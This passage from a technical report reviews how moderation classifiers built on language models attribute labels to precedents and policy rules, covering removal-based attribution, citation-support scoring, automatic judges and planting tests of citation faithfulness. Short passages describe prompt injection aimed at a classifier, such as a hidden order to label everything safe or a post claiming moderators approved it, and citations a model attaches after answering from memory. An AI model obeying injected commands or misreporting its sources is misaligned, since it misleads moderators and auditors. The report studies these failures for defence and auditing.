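| 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | Unsafe | No |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Safe | Yes |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Unsafe | Yes |

Case 3 is below its threshold, which leaves two votes for each label. The safe cases have a higher mean similarity, (0.89 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.875, than the unsafe cases, (0.91 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.865, so the label is "safe".

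Anyone can now work out which cases influenced the label by removing them one at a time and repeating the count. Removing either case 2 or case 4 makes "unsafe" win by two votes to one. Both cases were therefore necessary for the label, so the system could cite both. A system that cited only the most similar case would cite case 1, whose label is the opposite of the system's decision. In a live system, the next-nearest case would replace a removed one, so the person checking has to decide whether to count the replacement's vote.

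The thresholds also affect the label. If case 3 had a threshold of 0.87 instead of 0.90, it could vote and "unsafe" would win by three to two. Lu and colleagues set each threshold by trying different values on labelled posts and weighing the violations caught against the false alarms. A reviewer could not tell from comparing the post with case 3 that the threshold had excluded the case from the vote, so an audit record should include the thresholds as well as the cases.

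Each case also has a written rationale for its label. CaseLaw keeps these rationales for auditors and does not use them in the vote, so replacing them all with nonsense would not change any label. CaseLaw can truthfully report that case 4 helped decide the label, but it would be wrong to present case 4's rationale as the reason for the new decision.

Voting makes the last step transparent, but the similarities still come from two models. One writes the structured record of the post, and the other turns that record into an embedding. Lu and colleagues had several models write each record five times. With three general-purpose models, the set of five nearest cases changed between runs for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. With the company's specially trained model, the set never changed. A platform that uses an off-the-shelf model to write the records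 may therefore cite different precedents when it classifies the same post again.

CaseLaw's labels were fairly accurate on the company's test set, which sorts posts into four levels of risk. The table shows CaseLaw's results before and after the simulated policy change.

| Risk level | Precision, original policy | Recall, original policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
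| Safe | 85.3% | 88.3% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Low | 82.9% | 76.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |
| Medium | 84.8% | 81.0% | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| High | 85.3% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 83.8% |

It beat all five alternatives on every measure, including a version of Class-RAG that caught 78.3% of the high-risk posts under the original policy. The company was testing its own system, and the tests measure only the labels, not whether the precedents that decided the vote resembled the post in the ways that mattered.

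The results also depend on the library being large and varied. The average F1 across the four levels was 83.8% with 40,000 cases and 64.0% with 1,000. When Lu and colleagues kept 40,000 cases but made three quarters of them near-duplicates of others, the average was 69.5%.

Near-duplicates also make it harder to say which case influenced the label. In a majority vote with 12 "unsafe" cases and four "safe" ones, deleting any one case leaves the label unchanged, even though the 12 together determined it.

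### Removing a source and running the classifier again

When a language model reads the sources and writes the label, an engineer can measure a source's influence by removing it from the input, running the model again and seeing how much the probability of the label changes. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this kind of problem context attribution. They distinguish "contributive" attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement (influence, in this report's terms), from "corroborative" attribution, which finds sources that support it.

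A natural unit for the change is the log-odds. If the label has probability *p*, its log-odds are

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds are 0 when *p* is 0.5 and grow without limit as *p* approaches 1. They spread out probabilities that are close together near 0 or 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, because that halves the chance of the other label. A classifier such as Class-RAG already outputs the probability of "unsafe", so the log-odds are easy to compute.

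The simplest method removes one source at a time, which researchers call leave-one-out. It fails when two sources do the same job. Suppose the input for the man's message contains rule 4.2 (source A) and a precedent about a nearly identical threat (source B), and that the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Sources in the input | Probability of "unsafe" | Log-odds | Change from the full input |
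|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 3.48 | – |
| B only | 0.96 | 3.18 | −0.30 |
| A only | 0.96 | 3.18 | −0.30 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.00 | −3.48 |

Removing both sources shifts the log-odds by 3.48, which leaves the two labels about equally likely, but removing either one alone shifts them by only 0.30. Leave-one-out therefore makes both sources look unimportant, because whichever one remains still supports the label. Such overlap is common in retrieval, since passages similar to the same post tend to be similar to each other. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about documents retrieved for a single question.

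### Sharing the credit between duplicates

ContextCite removes sources in random combinations:

1. Draw a random subset of the sources, with each source as likely to be in as out.
2. Run the model on that subset and record the log-odds of the original statement.
3. Repeat this a few dozen times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

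For the two sources above, the formula is *b* + *w*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub>, where *v*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if source A is present and 0 if absent, and *v*<sub>B</sub> is the same for source B. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four rows of the table gives each source a weight of 1.74. A's weight is the average of what it adds when B is present (0.30) and when B is absent (3.18). The two weights sum to the joint effect of 3.48, and neither source looks irrelevant any more.

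The formula itself fits rather badly, though. It predicts log-odds of 2.46 with one source present and 4.20 with both, but the true values are 3.18 and 3.48. A sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either source is enough on its own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example in which two sentences do have roughly additive effects, and they report that linear formulas often predict the model's behaviour well. An engineer can check how well the formula fits a particular classifier by comparing its predictions with the results for subsets left out of the fit.

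The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain between players, averages what each source contributes when the sources are added one by one, over every possible order. A adds 3.18 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is also 1.74.

The two methods agree here only because there are two sources. Suppose the input contains five near-copies of one precedent, any one of which is enough to produce the label. A given copy then makes a difference only if the other four are absent, which happens in one in 16 random subsets. Given enough subsets, the linear fit assigns each copy a sixteenth of the joint effect, so all five together get less than a third of it. The Shapley value gives each copy a fifth. If the library has many duplicates, it is probably best to group near-identical passages first and remove each group as a whole.

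### What removal costs

Leave-one-out needs one extra run for each source. ContextCite can need fewer because usually only a few sources matter for a given statement. It fits a weight for each source using a method called LASSO, which pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero and so needs less data. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with 32 runs.

Computing exact Shapley values for *n* sources takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs, one for each subset. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, but a classifier may well use only a few. Class-RAG reads four examples and writes one token, so 16 short runs would give exact values for a decision. With 16 examples it would take 65,536 runs, and an engineer would have to estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which the examples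 can be added. Even 16 runs are too many for every post on a large platform, but they are practical for appeals and for a random sample of decisions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, not on safety labels. They used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs per context, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less computation at finding the sources whose removal made the statement less likely. One of those three picked the sources whose embeddings were closest to the statement, which is much like searching for a citation after the decision. Another used attention weights, which govern how much each token in a model draws on the others. It came close to ContextCite with Llama but did poorly with Phi, so attention weights are not a reliable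 substitute for a citation.

ContextCite also found commands that attackers had hidden in the context. When a command changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This could help a platform whose classifier reads text that outsiders can edit, such as a retrieved web page containing an order to label everything safe.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation attribution requires or to make it more detailed. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with smaller stand-in models and discards unpromising sources early, which is faster but somewhat less accurate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) returns to attention weights, but uses the results of removals to learn how to interpret them. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to single tokens, where fitting a separate linear formula each time,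 as ContextCite does, would take a lot of computation. That could show whether the word "burn" or the phrase "told the councillor" mattered more.

*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses another measure of change, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. This adds little for a classifier with only two labels, because one probability already describes the whole distribution and the divergence doesn't show whether the source made "safe" or "unsafe" more likely.

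*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out and gives a worked example in which leave-one-out fails because passages are redundant. *MaxShapley* (2025) quickly computes exact Shapley values for overlapping sources, but it starts from scores of how well each source supports each key point of an answer. Its results therefore divide the credit for support, and a passage can score highly even if the model would have written the same answer without it.

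Still, removing a source may leave an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Class-RAG was always trained with two safe and two unsafe examples per input, so if one is removed, part of the change in the log-odds may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of that example's content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention putting a placeholder where the source was. For Class-RAG, an unrelated example with the same label might work better, since the input would still have two examples of each label.

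A source can also score highly for influence without supporting the statement, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used such mismatches to detect wrong answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the sources that had most influenced its answer to a question and asked it whether the answer was correct. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than showing the model the entire context again.

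## Checking that the cited passage supports the label

Rerunning a classifier without a source can show that the source influenced the label, but not that it justified the label. Checking support is a separate job. It needs only the post, the policy and the classifier's written explanation, and it reveals nothing about influence. The usual procedure comes from question answering:

1. Split the explanation into claims that can each be true or false.
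2. Pair each claim with the passages that the explanation cites for it.
3. Judge whether those passages entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the claim.

The explanation "The message threatens violence, which rule 4.2 forbids" makes one claim about the message and one about the rule. Rule 4.2 entails the claim about the rule, but only the message can show that it contains a threat. A checker who compared the whole sentence with rule 4.2 alone would have to reject the explanation. The evidence for a safety label should therefore include the message itself.

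For the last step, researchers use either a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another, or a general language model with written instructions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) suggest that GPT-4o put "according to the citation" before the claim and ask whether the resulting statement is accurate.

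### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two scores for its benchmark, ALCE, and later work still builds on these scores. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if an inference model classifies the text *P* as entailing the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be the set of passages cited for *s*.

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement that cites at least one passage and for which φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the cited passages joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
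- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation *c* if its statement has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the statement alone, φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, and the other citations entail it without help, φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

The final scores are averages, over statements for recall and over citations for precision. Here is an invented explanation for the message to the councillor, with three claims and four citations:

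| Claim | Cited rule | Recall of the claim | Precision of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids threats of violence. | 4.2 | 1 | 1 |
| (same claim) | 5.1, on home addresses | (counted above) | 0 |
| A news report may quote a threat. | 4.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Threats against elected officials are more serious. | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three claims have support, so citation recall is 2/3. Two of the four citations count, so citation precision is 1/2. The citation to rule 5.1 doesn't count because rule 4.2 establishes the first claim without it. The last citation doesn't count because rule 4.2 doesn't mention officials.

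Under the formula, citations that support a claim only in combination still count. Suppose the claim is that the policy forbids threats unless a news report is quoting them. Neither rule 4.2 nor rule 4.3 entails this alone, but removing either one leaves the claim unsupported, so both citations count.

ALCE's formula handles partial support badly, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If a rule backs half of a claim and nothing backs the other half, the citation scores 0, the same as a citation of an irrelevant clause. Scoring such cases differently can change the results a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one GPT-3.5 system's citation precision rises from 39.5% with ALCE's formula to 72.3% with a revised one.

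ALCE also tested finding sources after the answer is written. ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions about equally well with and without retrieved passages, matching 40.4% of the reference answers with them and 38.3% without. Its citation recall was 73.6% when it was given five passages, but 26.7% when it answered from memory and a program then attached the closest passage to each statement.

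### How well automatic judges agree with people

Gao and colleagues found that their inference model's verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Since then, general language models have come to do much of this judging, and several studies have compared their verdicts with people's.

Thakur and colleagues used answers to web-search questions, taken from 45 entries to a shared evaluation. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports a check on 200 statements, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) covers five ways of classifying the citations of search-augmented models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) covers claims from long research reports, and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) covers Chinese legal research reports. Several of these studies use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than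 chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56% exact agreement on a three-level scale; 72% when people saw its answer first |
| *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* | Qwen3-80B | 81.0% exact agreement; kappa 0.71 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | A language model | 75% on whether a claim has full support, leaving out one system whose claims were often unclear |
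| *LegalCiteTrust* | A language model | Kappa 0.82 |

None of these studies used moderation decisions, and their tasks differ too much to rank the judges by these figures. The 56% is better than it looks, because the scale has three levels (full, partial and no support) and chance alone would have produced about 34%, given how often each side used each level. The 72% probably overstates the judge's performance. People who saw GPT-4o's answer first tended to change it only when it was plainly wrong, so they weren't judging independently.

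GPT-4o did better at comparing whole systems. Its ranking of the 45 entries was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 means identical order). A platform could therefore use a judge like this to help choose between two classifiers, even if it is too unreliable to decide a single appeal.

### Why a safety label needs more than entailment

Adding a rule to a policy can undo a conclusion that the other rules supported, whereas in ordinary logic, adding premises never undoes a conclusion. For example, "the post contains a threat" and "threats are forbidden" seem to establish that the post is unsafe, but the rule about news reports can change that. Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, and a judge who reads only the cited passage can't do it because the other relevant rules are missing.

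A cited rule supports an "unsafe" label only if three conditions hold:

- **Wording.** The rule says what the explanation claims it says.
- **Elements.** The content meets every element of the rule. If the rule forbids threats of violence against a person, there must be a threat, of violence, against a person.
- **Exceptions.** No exception or higher rule defeats the cited one. A higher rule might be a national law that takes precedence over the platform's policy.

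For the newspaper's post, the wording passes because rule 4.2 forbids threats of violence. Whether the elements pass depends on how one reads the rule. If it covers only threats the poster makes, the citation fails on the elements. If it covers any post that contains a threat, the elements pass, and the citation fails only on the third condition, because of rule 4.3.

The exception also has elements, which need the same care. A man who writes "BREAKING NEWS: I will burn your house down" uses journalistic language without quoting anyone.

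Standard citation scores would miss the newspaper error. If the explanation claims only that rule 4.2 forbids threats and cites rule 4.2, citation recall and precision are both 1. *LegalCiteTrust* is closer to a suitable test for safety labels because its judge checks whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies to the point at issue.

Another partial remedy takes less work if somebody has already listed the rules that decide each test case. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a paper on research assistants, multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of expected sources that the system cited. The expected sources for the newspaper's post are rules 4.2 and 4.3, so a classifier that cites only rule 4.2, and does so accurately, scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 instead of 1.

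### Rules that depend on other rules

The elements and exceptions are also where classifiers themselves go wrong. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested ten leading language models and five guardrail models on this, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- **Single rules.** About 16 rules that a model can judge one at a time. Some concern things the chatbot did or avoided doing. Others are distractors, on the same topic but not triggered.
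- **Dependencies.** About 29 rules, because the policy adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditional rules, which can make one stricter.
- **New frameworks.** About 33 rules with the same kinds of dependency, rewritten in the terms of an invented regulatory system, so that a model can't fall back on what it already believes about safety.

The model has to name every rule that the chatbot violated, usually five to seven of them. This table shows how often selected models got the whole set exactly right when they read the full policy:

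| Model | Single rules | Dependencies | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These scores count a case as correct only if the model judges every rule correctly, so small error rates on single rules lower them sharply. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% could therefore come mostly from the longer list rather than the exceptions. List length alone doesn't explain the result for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, OpenAI's guardrail model for custom policies. Its score on single rules would predict about 18% on the longer list, but it scored 2.0%. The new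 frameworks were harder for every model than length alone would explain.

Zhang and colleagues also had models judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged for them. They scored this comparison more leniently. In a case with six violated rules, a perfect answer earns 1, an answer with at most one missed rule and one false alarm earns 0.5, and anything worse earns 0.

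Averaged over the three levels, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score rose from 23.6 to 52.4 out of 100. GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2 to 55.5, with a gain of 13 points on dependencies and a loss of 6 on single rules. The other three guardrail models can't return a list of rules, so they took only the rule-by-rule test. The best of them averaged 27.6, and DynaGuard-8B averaged 6.5.

Part of the gain must come from how the rules are arranged, because somebody has already worked out which exceptions and conditions bear on the rule in question. A platform does the same when it stores rule 4.2 with a link to rule 4.3. Judging rule by rule also takes many more runs. The gain is large enough to justify them for a small guardrail model, at least for appeals, but probably not for GPT-5.5 unless the policy is full of exceptions.

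The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced in GPT-5.5 resemble the newspaper case. One rule prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot had said that "some might argue" AI deserves credit, then that most guidelines rule it out as a co-author. GPT-5.5 cited the correct turn of the conversation but flagged the rule anyway, because it reacted to the words and did not account for who held the view or whether the chatbot rejected it. Mistakes of this kind made up 54% of the sampled errors in cases where the conversation made clear whether the rule was broken.

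Another rule forbade giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data. GPT-5.5 applied it to the advice to "delete it after the event, perhaps", ignoring the word "exact". The most common error with exceptions was applying one whose conditions the conversation didn't meet. A reviewer could catch all of these errors by listing the elements of the rule and asking for the evidence for each.

SafePyramid has no human baseline, so we don't know how often a trained moderator would get the exact set right. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts then reviewed a sample and agreed with over 90% of it. The answer key may still contain errors, which matter more when one wrong rule fails the whole case. The scores also exclude refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the cases.

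### Almost perfect citations, many wrong decisions

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) compares 13 methods on 600 tasks about organisational policies, such as data protection and cloud procurement. The tasks are compliance work rather than content moderation, but the decisions ("not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review") resemble labels. All the methods that use a language model ran on the same small model, a version of Gemma 4.

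| Method | Correct decisions | Citation precision | Policy-reference recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 28.5% | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Standard RAG | 38.0% | 0.949 | 0.959 |
| LLM + RAG | 49.8% | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit | 53.8% | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit and controller | 61.2% | 1.000 | 0.984 |

Almost all the citations from "LLM + RAG", the strongest of the conventional methods, were good by these measures, but half its decisions were wrong. The correct answer was "needs review" in 272 of the 600 cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 45.3%.

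The main explanation is what the scores measure. Unlike ALCE's citation precision, the version here only checks that a cited passage was among those retrieved, which is the existence check that a simple program can do. Policy-reference recall checks whether the system cited the policies that the answer key expects, which is fairly easy with a collection of eleven short documents. Neither score checks that the passage entails anything, let alone that the case meets the rule's elements.

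The controller is a program that can overrule the model's decision by applying fixed logic to the retrieved policies. Switching it on changed 401 of the 600 decisions, including 181 from wrong to right and 137 from right to wrong. Citation precision and policy-reference recall stayed the same, so they can't be evidence about whether those decisions were justified.

Stricter scoring would narrow this gap but not close it. Even if every claim about a policy followed from the cited text, the model could still misread the case, overlook an exception or give the wrong answer after stating the right reasons. The exact accuracy figures deserve some caution because the policies are simplified samples, one expert set the answers, and the team used these tasks while developing its system.

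### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scales

ALCE's judge outputs yes or no. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for AI agents that make choices for a user, such as which financial product to buy. Its judge assigns each stated reason to one of six categories and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The examples here are invented to fit the newspaper's post.

| Category | Score | Example |
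|---|---|---|
| Clean-grounded: the evidence fully establishes the claim | 85–100 | "Rule 4.2 forbids threats of violence." |
| Minor overreach: right in substance, but too broad or too certain | 50–84 | "Rule 4.3 exempts all news reports." (It exempts quotations in them.) |
| Partially grounded: the evidence supports only a limited part | 1–49 | "Rule 4.2 forbids threats and requires a lifetime ban." |
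| Unsupported | 0 | "The platform adopted rule 4.2 after a public consultation." |
| Contradicted | 0 | "Rule 4.2 permits threats in private messages." (It permits none.) |
| Manipulation-driven: the claim rests on persuasive material | 0 | "Moderators have approved this post." (The poster wrote this in the post.) |

An engineer can use the categories to decide what to fix. Frequent overreach suggests that the model is dropping qualifiers, as GPT-5.5 did with "exact". Manipulation-driven claims suggest that people have learned what to write to change the classifier's label. A yes-or-no judge would mark most of these categories as failures without distinguishing between them.

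Finer scales also give judges more chances to disagree. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o and people disagreed mostly over partial support. In *LegalCiteTrust*, agreement rises from a kappa of 0.82 to 0.87 when the labels are converted to scores, because some neighbouring labels, such as "minor omission" and "consistent", share a score. A difference of a few points within one of Huang and colleagues' bands probably means very little.

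Averaging is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues average the scores of all the reasons, but they state that a high average does not show that the reasons together justify the decision, which they score separately. For the newspaper's post, an explanation that accurately claimed that rule 4.2 forbids threats and that the post contains one would average close to 100. Adding "no exception applies" would lower the average to about 67, even though the justification would be no worse.

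For a safety label, it seems best to count the citation as support only if the wording, the elements and the exceptions all pass, and to use the grades for diagnosis.

### When the judge is wrong

Automatic judges often overstate how well a source supports a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts checked 80 claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the model had found full support where the expert had not. GPT-4o was also more generous than the human judges in the study by Thakur and colleagues. It confused police with security specialists, overlooked the ends of sentences, and gave partial credit to passages that shared only a theme with the claim. The last error would be serious in moderation, where a judge could accept a ban on threats as partial support for flagging a news report about a threat.

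*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) reports that, on familiar data, simple measures of word overlap and embedding similarity performed within the margin of error of more elaborate judges. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a judge can do more than match topics.

Other judges are too strict. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five judges on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The judges marked between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. On 208 claims with human labels, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-4o accepted 46% and caught 92%. Readers therefore learn very little from a figure such as "3% unsupported citations" unless the platform names the judge.

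Much of this difference lies in where each judge draws the line, and an operator can move the line. Goo and colleagues propose the following method for judges that give a score:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have found to be unsupported, and sort the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a tolerable share of misses, α, and compute *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Send every new citation to a person if its score is no higher than the *k*-th score on the list.

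With 99 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the 99 old ones, so it falls at or below the 90th with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge sends more sound citations to the reviewers.

The guarantee depends on new errors resembling the old ones. If the 99 examples are all misquoted rules, it doesn't cover citations that quote a rule accurately but omit an exception. A platform should therefore include plenty of cases like the newspaper's post among the examples, and the judge has to see the exceptions as well as the cited rule.

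A second language model is a weak check on the first. Thakur and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed, and its labels mostly matched GPT-4o's. But a new human judge also agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge, in about half the cases compared with about a third. The original judges had missed statements in the middle of long passages, and sometimes seem to have relied on what they already knew. Human judges also need clear instructions and enough time, and they should reach their own verdict before they see the model's.

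*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends automatic judges for triage and a human with a written rubric for high-stakes decisions about support. For safety labels, the three conditions suggest a more specific way to divide the work. Checking whether a rule says what the explanation claims is mostly a reading task, and a tested model can do most of it. Whether the content meets the elements often depends on irony, slang or local politics, so uncertain cases should go to moderators who know the language and the place. Legal experts are needed when the cited source is a statute or a court decision, when two rules conflict and the policy doesn't rank them, or when the label could lead to a police report.

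## Testing whether a citation points to the text the model used

A moderator may confirm that rule 4.2, including its exceptions, supports the label on the man's message and still not know whether the rule influenced that label. She could test this by removing the rule and running the classifier again. She could also test the citation by changing the retrieved text in a way that should not affect it and checking whether it changes. Almost all the evidence from such tests comes from question answering, where the model cites a passage for each statement in an answer.

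### Copying four words into another passage

The planting test copies words from the model's answer into a passage that the model did not cite for them, to see whether the citation follows. Khan and Bhuyan run it in three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes four consecutive words from one sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and appends them to a passage that the sentence did not cite.
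3. The model answers again from the altered passages, with the same instructions, and the program checks which passage it now cites for that sentence.

One question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The program then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input.

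Those four words give the model no obvious reason to switch citations if it cites the passage where it found the fact, but they do if it answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words. The test therefore applies the condition that irrelevant additions should not change a faithful citation.

### What the 57% measures

Wallat and colleagues ran the first version of the test on Command R+, a much larger model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. The copied statements were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".

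| Document that received the copied words | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document that the answer already cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the runs in which the new answer repeated the old statement, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The 12% figure, for example, is 116 of 936 such runs.

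The 57% figure is how often the model cited a document after somebody had planted the model's own words in it. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, though it is often misquoted that way. The abstract by Wallat and colleagues itself describes up to 57% of citations as lacking faithfulness. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeat the figure as a share of citations.

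It also doesn't set an upper or lower limit on that share. A model that took the answer from passage 1 might still switch its citation to passage 4 once the same words appear there, and one that answered from memory might keep citing passage 1 because it remains the best match.

The gap between 12% and 57% may come partly from how Command R+ works, because it predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite before it writes the answer. That step may have filtered out many of the random documents, whereas the relevant ones had already passed the relevance check once. The low rate for random documents may therefore reflect this filter more than careful citing.

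### Subtracting what happens without planting

The model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so a raw rate can credit the planted words with too much. Khan and Bhuyan added a control, which is the same run without the planted words, and subtracted its result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control rate is zero by design for a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite. Deleting the four planted words restores the original input, and because the model always picks the most probable next token, it gives the original answer and citation again. For a passage borrowed from another question, the control rate has to be measured in new runs. Without planted words, the models cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 runs.

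The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Under loose scoring, a run counts as a hit if the new answer cites the altered passage anywhere. On Natural Questions, the control gave hits in all 69 runs because the researchers had selected passages that were already cited. The planted words lowered the rate by 16 percentage points, to 84% (58 of 69 runs). The 84% therefore reflects only this selection, though without the control it could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

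Strict scoring finds the sentence in the new answer that shares the most words with the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage. With this scoring, the attributable rates for already-cited passages were between 10.6% and 19.7%, though only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the same statement, which is closer to strict scoring, so the 55% in their study is probably not just a result of selection. However, they ran no control that could confirm this.

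The main measure used strict scoring and retrieved passages that the sentence had not cited. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and leads to longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference lowered the rate, and they advise against quoting a rate from a single dataset as a property of a model.

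All four rates are far below 57%. The models and their citation formats differ. Command R+ can attach several documents to one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original.

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results in their abstract as "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful". This repeats the mistake about the 57%, because the one-in-seven rate also describes what happens after planting.

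### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. Those teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's final answers against reference answers and rewards correct ones. The table shows the attributable rates for passages that were retrieved but not cited.

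| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Of the 12 differences from the base model, only R-Search's three-point drop on RAGTruth was statistically significant. So few significant differences are to be expected, because the rewards depend on the final answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but never on which passage the model cites. Rewards that also cover the reasoning might have a different effect.

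The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which is half the base model's rate of 14% on Natural Questions. It could easily have missed a training method that cut the rate to 10%. The results make a large improvement unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

The agents had also been trained to run their own searches, but here every model got the same five passages, which kept the comparison fair. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other effects of extra training on search tasks. Separating them would require another model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

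### Does a moved citation show that the answer came from memory?

Planting puts words from the claim into the altered passage. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, so it could be following those instructions when it cites a passage that now contains the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and say that checking a sample of cases by hand would show how often it happens, but they have not done this check.

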